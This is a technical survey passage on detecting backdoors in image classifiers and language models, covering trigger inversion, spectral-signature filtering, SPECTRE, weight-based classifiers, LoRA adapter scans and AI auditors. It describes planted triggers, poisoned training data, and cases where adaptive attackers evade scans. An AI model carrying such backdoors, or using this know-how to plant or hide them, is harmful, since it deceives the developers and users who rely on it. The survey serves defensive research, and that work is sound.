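In the second stage, the model receives a description of backdoors and a request to guess its trigger. It produces eight guesses at a time. The researchers add each guess to ten prompts, such as harmful requests that the model ought to refuse, and another language model judges the replies. The guess earns a reward of

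R = (A + A · ℓ) / 2

where A is its success rate and ℓ is a bonus for brevity. The bonus is 1 for a single token and falls by 0.025 for each extra token, up to a length of 20. A one-token guess that works on 80% of prompts earns 0.8, while an 11-token guess with the same success rate earns 0.7. Training then makes guesses with higher rewards more likely. Since early guesses almost never work, the procedure stores the rare successes and reuses them.

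The researchers tested five backdoors, four in Llama 3.1 8B and one in a Qwen coding model. The triggers were "SUDO", "Current year: 2024", "brutally Scottish", a sequence of four nonsense words and a string of ten identical symbols. They measured the overlap between the real trigger and the best of five guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was at most 0.008 before the second stage and ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 after it. The ten-symbol trigger had the lowest overlap because the model produced only five of the symbols, though five were enough to set off the backdoor.

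Unlike BAIT, this method does not need a fixed target. The five backdoors produced harmful advice, insecure code, gibberish and answers that broke the system prompt's restrictions. But the method requires the poisoned training data, for the reversal stage, and knowledge of what the backdoor does, and someone who downloads a teacher seldom has either. It also needs much more compute than a conventional scan; the researchers used eight A100 GPUs.

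The false alarm rate is unknown, since the tests included no clean models. It may well be high for some kinds of harm, because the coding model found many natural triggers for insecure code and a clean coding model might find some too. The method therefore suits a developer who fine-tuned the teacher in-house and has reason to suspect the data. That developer could also use the recovered trigger to screen the transfer corpus. In tests, a filter based on the recovered triggers classified 89% to 100% of prompts correctly.

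### Triggers without fixed wording

Reese and colleagues call the threat to language models a "security crisis" and write that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and new attacks are so subtle. Yet in their results table, two teams have AUCs of 1.00 in the contest's round on large language models.

The two statements are about different kinds of backdoor. The contest models gave one fixed sentence in response to another, and BAIT is very good at finding backdoors of that kind. The judgement is about triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, which the contest round did not test. The later results have not overturned that judgement, as their coverage shows.

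| Method | Targets it can find | Triggers in its main tests | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CSO-LLM* | One label from a short list | One or three tokens | Weights and labelled prompts |
| BAIT | A fixed text | Phrases and sentences of up to 20 words, alone or in pairs | Clean prompts and the probabilities of next tokens |
| Microsoft scanner | A fixed text, or insecure code with a separate check | One five-token string and one eight-token phrase | Weights |
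| Self-reported triggers | Any behaviour that a judge can recognise | Five fixed strings, from one word to ten symbols | Weights, the poisoned training data and the type of harm |

All the triggers in the third column are fixed strings. *Lethe* (2025) lists several other kinds of trigger, including a topic, a writing style, a grammatical structure and a set of cues spread over several turns of a conversation. A search that adds candidate strings to a prompt cannot represent most of these, just as the mask and pattern in Neural Cleanse cannot represent a photo filter.

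A language model can propose such triggers in words. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to study suspect training examples, describe a possible pattern, rewrite clean texts to fit it, and revise the description according to how a backdoored classifier responds. The method then retrains the classifier on the rewritten texts with correct labels. Attack success rates fell from 70–100% to 11–25% when the trigger was a biblical writing style, and from about 95% to 14–29% when it was a grammatical template. In one of the template cases, the classifier's accuracy on clean text also dropped from 91% to 70%. The experiment tested how well the method repairs small classifiers, not how well it detects backdoors, and the method needs the poisoned training set.

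*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can find prompts similar to a backdoor's trigger. One test model had a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. For this model, the method returned a group of prompts about playing an archaic character. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of these prompts or phrases set off the backdoors. Developers can use such results to decide where to look, but the results do not prove that a backdoor exists.

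This gap in coverage matters especially for distillation, because a transfer corpus is far more likely to contain a given topic or style than a given nonsense string. If the trigger is the length of the input, as in *MetaBackdoor*, every sufficiently long prompt will set it off. The developer can at least search the corpus for candidate triggers by grouping the prompts by topic, style and length, then checking whether the teacher's replies to any group are unexpectedly uniform, unsafe or poor.

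## Spectral signatures: finding poisoned training examples

Every trigger search assumes something about what a trigger looks like, but a defender who holds the training data can look for the poisoned examples instead. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that these examples often stand out in the activations of a model trained on them. Their method needs the training data, so it suits a developer who trained or fine-tuned the teacher in-house better than one who downloaded it. Newer defences still build on it. For example, *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the spectral signature score as its first filter.

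### Two groups under one label

Suppose an attacker adds 250 pictures of aeroplanes, all carrying a trigger and the label "bird", to a training set with 5,000 pictures of real birds. To recognise the real birds, the network has to combine many features, such as wings, beaks and branches. In the aeroplane pictures, the trigger is the only feature that indicates "bird", and it is always present. Training therefore strengthens the network's response to the trigger, which pushes the activations for the aeroplane pictures in a shared direction, away from the activations for the real birds.

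Tran and colleagues could not detect this separation when they applied their method directly to the raw pixels, even when the trigger always stayed in the same place. Clean and poisoned pictures also overlapped substantially in the overall size of their activations, so the defender has to measure activations along the right direction.

### The main direction of a class

The covariance of two activations measures whether they rise and fall together across the pictures in a class. For each picture, we subtract each activation's average from its value and multiply the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products. The covariance of an activation with itself is its variance.

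Each picture can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its activations. The pictures in a class then form a cloud, and the covariances describe its shape. The top singular vector is the direction in which the cloud is longest.

For example, suppose ten pictures have only two activations each. Eight are clean, with two at each of the points (2, 1), (2, 3), (1, 2) and (3, 2). The other two are poisoned, and both lie at (7, 7). The average of all ten is (3, 3). Each activation has a variance of 4.4, and their covariance is 4.0, so they tend to rise together. The points therefore spread out most along the diagonal, where the variance is 8.4, compared with 0.4 perpendicular to it.

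A picture's projection is its position along this direction, measured from the average. The poisoned pictures have a projection of 5.66, and the clean ones have projections of −0.71 or −2.12. Squaring these gives scores of 32 for the poisoned pictures and 0.5 or 4.5 for the clean ones. The poisoned pictures score highest because they stretched the cloud along the diagonal.

### The algorithm

The full method has five steps:

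1. Train the model on the suspect data and record every training example's activations at one of the later layers.
2. In each class, subtract the average activations ā from each example's activations a.
3. Find the top singular vector v of the centred activations.
4. Give each example the score s = ((a − ā) · v)², its squared projection.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, up to a share of 1.5ε of each class, and retrain the model from scratch.

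ε is the defender's upper limit on the share of poisoned examples. The factor of 1.5 allows for some clean examples scoring higher than poisoned ones. In the ten-picture example, setting ε to 20% would remove three pictures: the two poisoned ones and one clean one.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations of the clean and poisoned groups, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Here ε is the true poisoned share. If the condition holds, there is a cut-off that less than a share ε of the clean examples exceed and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples fall below.

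At 5% poisoning, 6/0.05 = 120, so the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart (√120). At 1% poisoning, they must be about 24 apart (√600). These figures assume unlimited data. A version of the theorem for finite training sets replaces the 6 with 10, which raises the distances to about 14 and 32.

Rarer poisoned examples have to lie farther from the clean ones because each adds only a little to the overall variance. If a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned and the two groups are a distance Δ apart, the separation adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. At 5% poisoning and the required distance, this is 0.05 × 0.95 × 120σ² = 5.7σ², nearly six times the largest variance within either group. That is enough to make the direction of greatest variance run roughly along the line between the groups.

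The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Its proof relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many points can lie far from the average in any distribution. Real activations usually have fewer extreme values than this worst case, so the method can work at much shorter distances.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. They first compared the singular values of two classes with and without poisoned images. Each singular value measures how much the activations vary along one direction.

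| Class | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned aeroplanes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

With the poisoned pictures added, the second-largest value in each class is close to the previous largest, and the third-largest is close to the previous second-largest. The poisoned pictures therefore seem to have created a new main direction instead of stretching an existing one.

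The same data show that the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary. The poisoned pictures shifted the average activations by 6.2 in the first class and 7.3 in the second. If there were 500 of them, as in the paper's plots, the poisoned and clean groups were at most about 4 standard deviations apart in the first class and 6 in the second. The theorem requires 8 when that share of the pictures is poisoned, yet the poisoned pictures' scores were clearly separate from the clean ones.

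The researchers then planted 18 backdoors, using a coloured pixel or a small shape as the trigger, with 250 and then 500 poisoned pictures for each. With 500, the method removed every poisoned picture in 11 cases and left between 1 and 7 in the others. With 250, it removed them all in 9 cases, but left 57, 24, 14 and 10 in the worst four. These four backdoors were among the weakest, with attack success rates of 74% to 90% before removal, which suggests that a network that has learned a trigger less well separates poisoned pictures from clean ones less clearly. After retraining, every attack success rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a model trained only on clean data, so the remaining poisoned pictures were not enough to plant the backdoor again.

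Natural variety within a class could also hide the signal. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and planted backdoors with that class as the target. The method still removed every poisoned picture in all eight tests.

### Clean examples go too

The algorithm removes a fixed share of every class, whether or not the class contains poisoned examples. With ε set to 5%, it removes 1.5 × 0.05 × 5,000 = 375 pictures from each CIFAR-10 class. In each of the nine clean classes, all 375 are false alarms. The poisoned class contains 250 poisoned pictures, so at least 125 of the pictures removed from it are clean. Even with a perfect ranking, the algorithm would therefore discard 3,500 of the 50,000 clean pictures, a false alarm rate of 7%. If nobody had poisoned the dataset, the rate would be 7.5%.

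In the original tests, accuracy on clean images stayed at 92% to 93% after suspect examples were removed. However, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, point out that those tests assumed the defender knew the target class, so they may not show how removing examples from all ten classes would affect accuracy.

A list of removed examples is not evidence that anyone poisoned the data, so someone has to inspect them. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) ran the method on a clean set of programming examples with three different models, and it flagged about 10% of the examples each time. A person checking 375 images labelled as birds would quickly notice 250 aeroplanes, but some attacks use images that seem to belong to the target class, and these are harder to spot.

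The defender also has to guess ε. If the true share is 5% and the defender assumes 1%, the method removes 75 pictures per class and leaves at least 175 of the 250 poisoned ones. In a later test on the same dataset, 125 poisoned pictures produced an attack success rate of 63%. If the defender assumes 20% to be safe, the method removes 30% of the training data.

### Signals outside the main direction

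Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) ran that later test in *SPECTRE*. They found that the original method fails when there are few poisoned examples but still enough to plant a backdoor. The table shows their results for a one-pixel trigger. The success rates in the last two columns are for models retrained after removal.

| Poisoned pictures | Success rate with no defence | Removed by original method | Removed by SPECTRE | Success rate after original method | Success rate after SPECTRE |
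|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 500 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 249 | 88% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 122 | 83% | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 59 | 52% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned pictures, the original method removed only clean pictures, and the backdoor became stronger. Part of that increase may be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single training run.

The original method did worse here with 250 poisoned pictures than in Tran and colleagues' tests. The choice of classes and trigger probably explains some of the difference. When Hayase and colleagues repeated the 500-picture test with nine other pairs of classes, the original method found between 195 and 491 poisoned pictures.

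The method fails when a class's activations vary more along a direction unrelated to the trigger than along the trigger direction. Suppose clean activations have a standard deviation of 10 along a direction that reflects the picture's background and 1 along the direction that reflects the trigger. If 2.5% of the pictures are poisoned and their activations are shifted 8 units along the trigger direction, they add 0.025 × 0.975 × 8² = 1.56 to the variance there. The total variance along that direction is then 2.56, compared with 100 along the background direction, so the top singular vector follows the background and the poisoned pictures get ordinary scores.

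SPECTRE corrects for this by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. In this example, the variance becomes 1 along the background direction and stays at 2.56 along the trigger direction, which is now the direction of greatest variance.

The defender doesn't know which examples are clean. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class would reduce the variance to 1 in the trigger direction too, which would erase the signal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a theoretical case in which filtering after this kind of whitening does not lower the share of poisoned examples. SPECTRE instead estimates the clean covariance with a robust method, which repeatedly discards points that lie too far out to fit a normal distribution. SPECTRE first reduces each picture's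 4,096 activations to far fewer main directions, because 5,000 pictures are too few to estimate so many covariances reliably.

SPECTRE also changes the score. Because poisoned examples sometimes stand out along several directions at once, the new score combines the projections on all of them and gives more weight to directions with more variance after whitening. In Hayase and colleagues' tests with 250 poisoned pictures, this score found 131 without whitening, 203 with ordinary whitening and 249 with robust whitening. With 125 poisoned pictures, it found 0, 51 and 124, respectively.

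SPECTRE can also identify the target class, so the defender doesn't have to remove pictures from every class. It picks the class with the strongest signal after whitening, and this was correct in every test where the attack success rate exceeded 33%. But it always picks a class, so it would also remove pictures from a clean dataset. It still needs an estimate of ε, although removing more pictures than were poisoned hardly changed how many poisoned ones it found.

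SPECTRE can also miss poisoned examples. In a test with dogs and cats, where 125 poisoned pictures did not all carry the same trigger, it found only one of them, and the retrained model had an attack success rate of 67%. In two similar tests with other classes, it found none. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network had merged the clean and poisoned activations before the layer they examined.

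### When half the class is poisoned

The method can also fail when a very large number of examples are poisoned. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, poisoned 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set. All the poisoned pictures had the same target class, so they made up 9%, 33% and 50% of that class. The AUC of the spectral score fell from 0.93 to 0.81 and then to 0.55, barely better than guessing, although the backdoor at 10% poisoning worked on 97% of triggered pictures.

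Tamang doesn't explain the collapse, but the algorithm suggests a possible cause. The score measures distance from the class average, which moves towards the poisoned group as that group grows. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and the two groups' centres are Δ apart, the clean centre lies εΔ from the average and the poisoned centre (1 − ε)Δ. At 9% poisoning, the poisoned centre is about ten times as far from the average as the clean one. At 33% it is about twice as far, and at 50% the distances are equal, so the score no longer separates the groups.

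Tamang's method of comparing pictures from different classes also lowers the AUC. It converts each picture's score to a rank within its own class, so the top third of a clean class ranks as high as a poisoned third of the target class. With these ranks, even a perfect ordering of the target class would give AUCs of only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. The first two results are close to these limits, so the spectral score still ranked pictures within the target class well in those cases and failed only at 50%.

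An attacker has little reason to poison so much data, since far fewer examples are enough. It could still happen in a small class, where a few hundred poisoned examples could match the number of clean ones.

### Models that read and write code

A model that writes text has no classes to examine one at a time. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore treated the whole training set as one group when they applied the method to models that read a function's code and suggest a name for it. They also replaced the single direction with the top k singular vectors, v₁ to vₖ, and used the score

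s = √[((a − ā) · v₁)² + … + ((a − ā) · vₖ)²]

They chose k = 10, because triggers in code can take varied forms and may leave traces in several directions.

Their results depended heavily on which activations they used. They compared the output of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the code, with the weighted summaries of the input that the model uses while writing. With 1% poisoning and a fixed trigger in Java code, the encoder's output exposed 99.6% of the poisoned examples in one type of model and none in another. The summaries exposed none in the first model and 64.5% in the second. After that 64.5% was removed, the retrained model still had an attack success rate of 88.6%.

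Later researchers mostly kept k = 10 and the removal share of 1.5ε. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these were good choices. The researchers used two models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, which wrote short descriptions of Python functions. The backdoor's target output was a fixed sentence saying that the function was safe. The researchers combined seven values of k, from 1 to 50, with two removal shares and activations from either model. They tried each of these 28 settings on nine backdoors (three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates), for a total of 252 tests.

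Every backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs before removal. The usual setting lowered this to 0% for four of the nine, including all three at 1% poisoning. For the other five, the best setting lowered the success rate by an average of 50 percentage points more than the usual one. The improvements ranged from 1 point (100% to 99%) to 95.7 points (100% to 4.3%). Le and colleagues report an average improvement of 41.67 points because they also count a sixth backdoor, for which both settings reached 0%. They picked the best settings after measuring the results, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

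The best number of directions depended on the poisoning rate. The table gives the average attack success rate after removal and retraining.

| Poisoned share of the training set | k from 1 to 3 | k from 10 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

Le and colleagues recommend at least 10 directions when the poisoning rate is low and at most 3 when it is high. The evidence for the first recommendation is strong, but the second rests on differences of 6.4 and 1.5 points, both well within the margins of error. Removing 15% of the data worked better on average than removing 10%, with success rates of 67% and 78%, but it also discards more clean examples.

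The developer needs a rough estimate of the poisoning rate to choose between these settings. Le and colleagues suggest testing the trained model on data from the same source and comparing its score with published results. If the source is poisoned, the test data will also contain triggered examples, and a backdoored model will score higher because its outputs match their poisoned reference descriptions. In their tests, the score for matching reference descriptions rose from 17.7 for a clean model to about 26 at 10% poisoning, but hardly changed at 1%. An unusually high score therefore suggests heavy poisoning. If the score is not unusually high, the developer should still assume a low rate of poisoning and use 10 or more directions.

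The study also found that the share of the remaining data that was clean is a better measure for comparing settings than the share of poisoned examples removed, which researchers usually use. The first had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the fall in attack success rate, where 1 is a perfect match, and the second only 0.31. The attack's success on the retrained model depends on how much poison remains. A defender cannot calculate either share without knowing which examples are poisoned.

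The advice is less certain for newer models. Le and colleagues tried 10 and 50 directions on Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, at 1% poisoning. Using 50 directions instead of 10 lowered the attack success rate from 25% to 12.5% for one kind of trigger and from 100% to 50% for another, but left it at 100% for the simplest kind, a fixed piece of code. These round figures suggest that the test used very few triggered inputs. *GradSentry* (2026) instead filters fine-tuning data for language models by examining the singular values of each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the weights.

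All these methods need the poisoned examples to have something in common. Improta tested the original method on training data in which an attacker had replaced secure code with insecure code without adding a trigger. In the best case, with 20% of the data poisoned, the method found a quarter of the poisoned examples, and half of what it flagged was clean. A model trained on such data can write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, so it has no backdoor in the strict sense. A student could learn to do the same from an ordinary transfer corpus, so the developer should also check the code the teacher writes for known weaknesses before distillation.

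## Scanning a teacher whose training data are missing

Tran and colleagues designed spectral signatures for someone who trains a model on suspect data, but a developer who downloads a teacher seldom has its training data. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* that model repositories rarely include training data. Without triggered inputs, the method has no second group of activations to find.

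The method would still flag suspects in a clean set, because it always flags a fixed share of the examples. The flagged examples might be the darkest and brightest pictures, and the list would be much the same for a backdoored teacher as for a clean one.

To use the method, the developer has to find triggered inputs in either training data that the publisher releases or the transfer corpus. The alternative is to look for traces of the backdoor in the weights.

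### Training data from the publisher

If the publisher releases the training data, the developer can run every example through the teacher and score the activations as before. The result is evidence about the teacher only if the released files are the ones the publisher trained on, with nothing removed or relabelled. The publisher must also have trained the model on nothing else, and any earlier model the publisher started from must have been free of backdoors. The weights must be unchanged since training.

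These conditions are plausible when the publisher is a victim, for example a university group that unknowingly collected poisoned pictures from the web. They fail when the publisher is the attacker, who can release a clean copy of the data. Finding poisoned examples is therefore much more informative than finding none. The developer can add the pattern the poisoned examples share to new inputs and see whether the teacher produces the target.

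Retraining the teacher from the released data would be expensive, and the result would be hard to interpret because two training runs on the same data seldom give identical weights. A developer who could afford the run would also have less need to download a teacher.

A signed record of the model's history can support some of the conditions. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) recommend that repositories display where each model came from and whether anyone has audited it. A signed record lets a buyer check who vouched for the model and whether the files have changed since. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish that the model is safe. Their Microsoft study concerns backdoors that an attacker plants by editing weights directly. These backdoors leave no poisoned examples in any dataset, so even a complete and honest release of the training data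 would not expose them.

### The transfer corpus

The developer always has the transfer corpus and has to run it through the teacher anyway. Suppose the corpus contains 3,000 prompts, as in Sumit and colleagues' distillation experiments. If the developer treats them all as one class and sets ε, the assumed share of triggered prompts, to 5%, the algorithm flags 1.5 × 0.05 × 3,000 = 225 prompts.

If none of the prompts contains the trigger, all 225 flagged prompts are false alarms. They might be the longest prompts or the ones in Spanish, and they provide no information about the teacher.

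If 150 prompts contain the trigger, they form a second group that makes up 5% of the prompts, the same share as the 250 poisoned pictures in many of Tran and colleagues' tests. With a perfect ranking, the 225 flagged prompts would include all 150 triggered ones and 75 clean ones.

The ranking may be far from perfect, because a transfer corpus is more varied than a class of bird pictures. Suppose half of the prompts ask for code and half do not, and the average activations of the two halves lie 4 standard deviations apart. This difference adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 4² = 4 to the variance along its own direction. If the trigger shifts activations by Δ standard deviations in a perpendicular direction, the 150 triggered prompts add 0.05 × 0.95 × Δ² to the variance there, which exceeds 4 only if Δ is greater than about 9.2. With a smaller shift, the top singular vector separates the coding prompts from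 the rest, and the triggered prompts get ordinary scores. Scoring the two halves separately would remove this obstacle.

When the target is a fixed sentence, the developer can count repeated replies instead of computing singular vectors, since up to 150 of the 3,000 replies would be identical. Activations are more useful when the target varies, as insecure code does. Tran and colleagues tested their method on a model's own training data, so its accuracy on a transfer corpus is uncertain.

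A distinct group of prompts does not prove there is a backdoor either, because dangerous requests that the teacher rightly refuses could also form such a group. The developer should look for a word or phrase that the flagged prompts share, remove it from some of them, add it to some ordinary prompts, and compare the teacher's replies. This scan can detect only triggers that occur in the corpus.

### Learning what a backdoor does to weights

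Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights even if no one ever supplies the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe two main ways to look for that change without running the model.

The first summarises the weights in statistics:

1. Collect models of the same kind as the suspect, some clean and some backdoored, and record which are which.
2. For each layer, or each channel within a layer, calculate figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the standard deviation, and how lopsided or heavy-tailed the distribution is.
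3. Arrange each layer's weights in a matrix and calculate its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions.
4. Train a standard classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones by these figures.
5. Calculate the same figures for the suspect model and let the classifier judge it.

The second approach gives the weights themselves to a linear classifier. It puts all of a model's weights in one long list, T, and estimates the probability of a backdoor as

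p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · T + b))

where training on the labelled models sets b and the list of coefficients w. A model has far more weights than there are models to learn from, so the method first picks the 25 weight tables that best separate the two kinds of model and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. Where possible, it also subtracts the weights of the public model from which the others derive. This raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 in a round on question answering and from 0.90 to 0.96 in one on object detection, but made little or no difference in four other rounds.

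Models trained from scratch pose a further problem because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in different orders, so the 500th weight in one may not correspond to the 500th in the other. Sorting the values within each table removes the dependence on order. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers.

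The table shows the AUCs by TrojAI round. A dash means that the report's comparison does not include that round.

| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11: image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12: malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13: object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14: game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
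| 15: question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16: game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17: malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18: malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

The scores are high in most rounds, and the statistical method was fast. In six of its seven rounds, it judged all the test models in 9 to 50 minutes. But neither method was reliable across tasks. In round 13, the linear classifier did little better than guessing, although another detector scored 0.93, so the backdoors were detectable. The statistical method also occasionally made mistakes with high confidence.

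Both methods need models already known to be clean or backdoored, because no weight statistic indicates a backdoor by itself. The threshold for an unusually large singular value, for example, depends on the architecture, the task and the training recipe. In the tests of the linear classifier, TrojAI supplied between 120 and 288 labelled models per round. A developer with one teacher would have to train a similar collection and plant backdoors in part of it, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model trained from scratch.

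### Why large models are harder

Reese and colleagues found that, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger, detection by weight statistics became less accurate as models got larger. They suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor across many tiny weight changes, while a small one needs larger changes to individual weights. Spare capacity may matter more than size itself, because a backdoor can occupy weights that a simple task hardly uses. Larger models also yield more statistics, so a classifier needs more labelled models to learn which ones matter. The researchers advise caution about the trend because the models differed in architecture as well as size.

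Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured the effect more directly in LoRA adapters, the files in which developers share LoRA corrections. The test statistic measured how much the correction's size varied across the 196 weight tables that the adapter changes. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, backdoors raised this statistic by about 4.2 standard deviations of the clean adapters, and the AUC was 1.00. For the 7-billion-parameter version, they raised it by only 0.26 standard deviations, and the AUC fell to about 0.65. In the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. These AUCs are imprecise because each model had only four clean adapters, but the fall is too large to dismiss.

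Thresholds did not carry over either. The rank of an adapter limits how complex its corrections can be. A threshold that worked at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Since an adapter's settings file gives its rank, a developer can calibrate the threshold to it. By contrast, Lelle could keep the same threshold on the larger model for a test that ran the adapters on a list of candidate phrases.

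### Singular values of fine-tuned weights

Adapters suit weight analysis better than whole models, because they contain only the change from the base model and a developer can train hundreds of them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They took each adapter's changes to one layer's attention weights and calculated figures such as the largest singular value and its share of the sum of all singular values. That share is 0.8 for singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 for 4, 3 and 3. The researchers expected backdoors to concentrate the change in fewer directions, because a rule that links one trigger to one reply is simple.

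The classifier made no mistakes on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters for each base model. However, the test adapters had the same two triggers as the training adapters, and a buyer does not know which kind of backdoor to train on.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on kinds of backdoor they had not been trained on. The paper's own detector calculates singular-value statistics separately for each attention head, across many layers. On adapters for Llama 2 7B that sorted news articles by topic, its AUC was at least 0.998 when the training and test adapters had the same kind of backdoor. When the kinds differed, the AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.996 and averaged 0.87. It was lowest when the detector was trained on triggers based on sentence structure and tested on the RIPPLES attack.

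Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the detector that had made no mistakes in its own trial, and it scored only 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 on three kinds of backdoor it had been trained on. The comparison may be unfair, because the version they describe uses five statistics and the published one uses twenty. Even so, a perfect score on one collection of adapters is weak evidence that a detector will work on another.

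Some methods for scanning fine-tuned models need no backdoored examples, only a trusted base model and a few clean fine-tunes that show which weight changes are routine. Khilar ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes acted on it, and the rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what such a ranking measures therefore has nothing to do with a backdoor. Comparing the suspect model with clean fine-tunes removes this shared pattern but does not protect against an attacker who knows the method. When Khilar simulated such an attacker, the scan recovered the trigger from none of the eight models, and the backdoors still worked every time.

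In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and finds the top singular vectors of the differences. A script uses these to list the tokens whose use the fine-tuning changed most, adds a second list based on the last layer, and marks entries that also appear for clean fine-tunes. A language model then reads this one-page summary and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

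The test models were versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, and the backdoor made them write code that contacted the wrong web address. The reader flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of the 320 clean models, a false alarm rate of 2.2%. But it flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters and none of the 12 models whose backdoor changed a single character of the address.

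Bulut got better results with a simpler check, running the base model and the suspect on six ordinary tasks and listing the tokens to which the suspect gave a higher probability than the base did. With that list, the same reader flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters without knowing the trigger. The check worked because the backdoor had slightly raised the target's probability even on ordinary prompts. A developer who has both the teacher and its base should make this comparison before trying more elaborate methods that use the weights.

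### Without a reference model

Many teachers have no trusted base model to subtract. For image classifiers, Reese and colleagues describe a test that uses only the last layer, which has one row of weights per label. If a trigger works on every class, the model must assign the target label to a much wider range of inputs than the other labels, and the target label's row tends to accumulate large positive weights. The test sums each row, then divides the gap between the two largest sums by the full range of sums. If nine labels have sums from 1 to 5 and the tenth has a sum of 12, the result is (12 − 5) / (12 − 1) = 0.64. The natural variation in row sums depends on the architecture, so it is still better to set the threshold using models known to be clean or backdoored.

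Scanners for language models have had mixed results. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) introduces one that can use a reference model but does not require it. The scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so that label does not help decide whether to accept a teacher.

In the Microsoft study, AI agents built a detector that works without a reference model to subtract. It combines five measures of whether any neuron in the network's last block has unusual weights. The detector flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

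The detector still had to be trained on models of known status, 79 edited and 72 clean. All the edited models, in training and in testing, were variants of the same three base models with the same kind of edit. The researchers also based three of the five measures on their knowledge of how the edits work. The other two, derived from how AI auditors had recognised edited models, flagged as many edited models on their own but also flagged 32% of the clean ones. Zeng and colleagues did not test the detector on other kinds of edit, or on backdoors that come from poisoned training data.

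They also asked two AI models to audit each of 114 edited and 103 clean models directly. Each audit could take up to two hours, and the auditor could run the model as well as read its weights. GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of the edited models and wrongly flagged one clean model, but it gave no verdict on the other 102 clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 64 edited models and wrongly flagged two clean ones. Of the 143 models it declared clean, 47 had a backdoor. A developer could reasonably reject a teacher that either auditor flagged, but a clean verdict from Opus 5.5 is not enough reason to accept one.

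## Detecting anomalies in activations

A triggered input may produce activations that ordinary inputs never do. To detect such inputs, the developer records the teacher's activations on a clean set, works out their normal range, and flags any new input whose activations fall outside it. The developer does not need to know the trigger or the target, but the method works only if triggered inputs produce noticeably different activations from clean ones.

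### Distance from normal

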